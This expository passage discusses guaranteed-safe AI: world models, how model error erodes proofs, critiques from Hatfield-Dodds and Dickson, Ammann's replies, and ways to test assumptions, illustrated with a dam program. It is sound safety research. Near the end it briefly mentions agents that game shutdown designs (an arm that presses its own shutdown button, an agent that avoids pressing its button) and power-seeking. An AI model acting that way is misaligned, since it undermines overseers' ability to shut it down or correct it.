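Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from simulators that nobody can inspect, through models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. They concede that engineers may be unable to write accurate models of people, economies or ecosystems by hand. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring a proof that covers them all. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

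A footnote shows how errors in the model would weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a step lasts one minute and $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000. The guarantee is then about 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year. The verifier can't supply $\epsilon$, which has to come from evidence about the world. That value also has to hold for the policy the system actually follows, which may lead it into situations where nobody has tested the model.

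In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this approach only replaces one problem with another, because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather use the time to ask directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

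Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being precise. One could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

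Her answer makes the problem much smaller, but the guarantee still assumes there is no other route to harm. Dickson mentions one, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools.

Ammann adds that engineers can monitor a system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. A commenter objected that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which is what monitoring tests. The commenter also doubted that useful models of this kind are feasible, and that objection is harder to answer without a working example. Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots and considers it better suited to electricity grids and supply chains. ARIA's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which operates in a much simpler environment.

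### Three tests for an assumption

The reservoir program, which opens the gates of a 10-metre dam when the water reaches 8 metres, can illustrate three ways to test an assumption. Its safety proof assumed that rain raises the water by less than 1 metre a day and that fully open gates stop any rise.

The first test is to weaken an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. If rain could raise the water by almost 2 metres a day, water that started below 8 metres would still end the day below 10, and the gates would open the next morning. The assumption about rain therefore has plenty of room for error. But the assumption about the gates must hold exactly, because if the water can rise even slightly with the gates open, a long enough storm will flood the valley. In the off-switch game, replacing a perfect person with one who sometimes errs showed how many mistakes the person can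 make before the result fails.

Another test is to keep every assumption and look for a case within the model that satisfies the theorem but defeats its purpose. For example, a program that leaves every gate open all year keeps the water below the top of the dam but empties the reservoir, so the definition of success should have included a minimum water level. Other examples are the mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button, for utility indifference, and the agent that never gets round to pressing its button, for tiling agents. Ammann suggests using AI to search for such cases.

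The remaining test is to measure the assumption in real systems. For the reservoir, that means looking up the largest recorded daily rise and timing the gates in a flood. For the power-seeking theorems, it would mean training many agents on rearranged rewards.

Mohammad and Sheikh both measured and weakened an assumption in their work on translation errors. They proved that enough probes will almost certainly expose a wrong translation, assuming that Lean's automatic tools can settle every probe. For the hardest kind of error to detect, they estimate that a probe exposes it 31% of the time, so 15 probes should catch it with a probability of at least 99%. But they also found that the tools fail on about 7% of the probes that they should be able to settle within 30 seconds. To allow for this, they subtract 0.07 per probe from the guaranteed probability. With 15 probes, the resulting guarantee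 is below zero.

A direct calculation gives a better answer. If the failures are independent of what the probes would have revealed, each probe still exposes the error with probability $0.31\times0.93\approx0.29$, and the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is

$$1-(1-0.29)^{15}\approx 99.4\%.$$

The original assumption is false, but replacing it with the measured failure rate makes almost no difference to the result.
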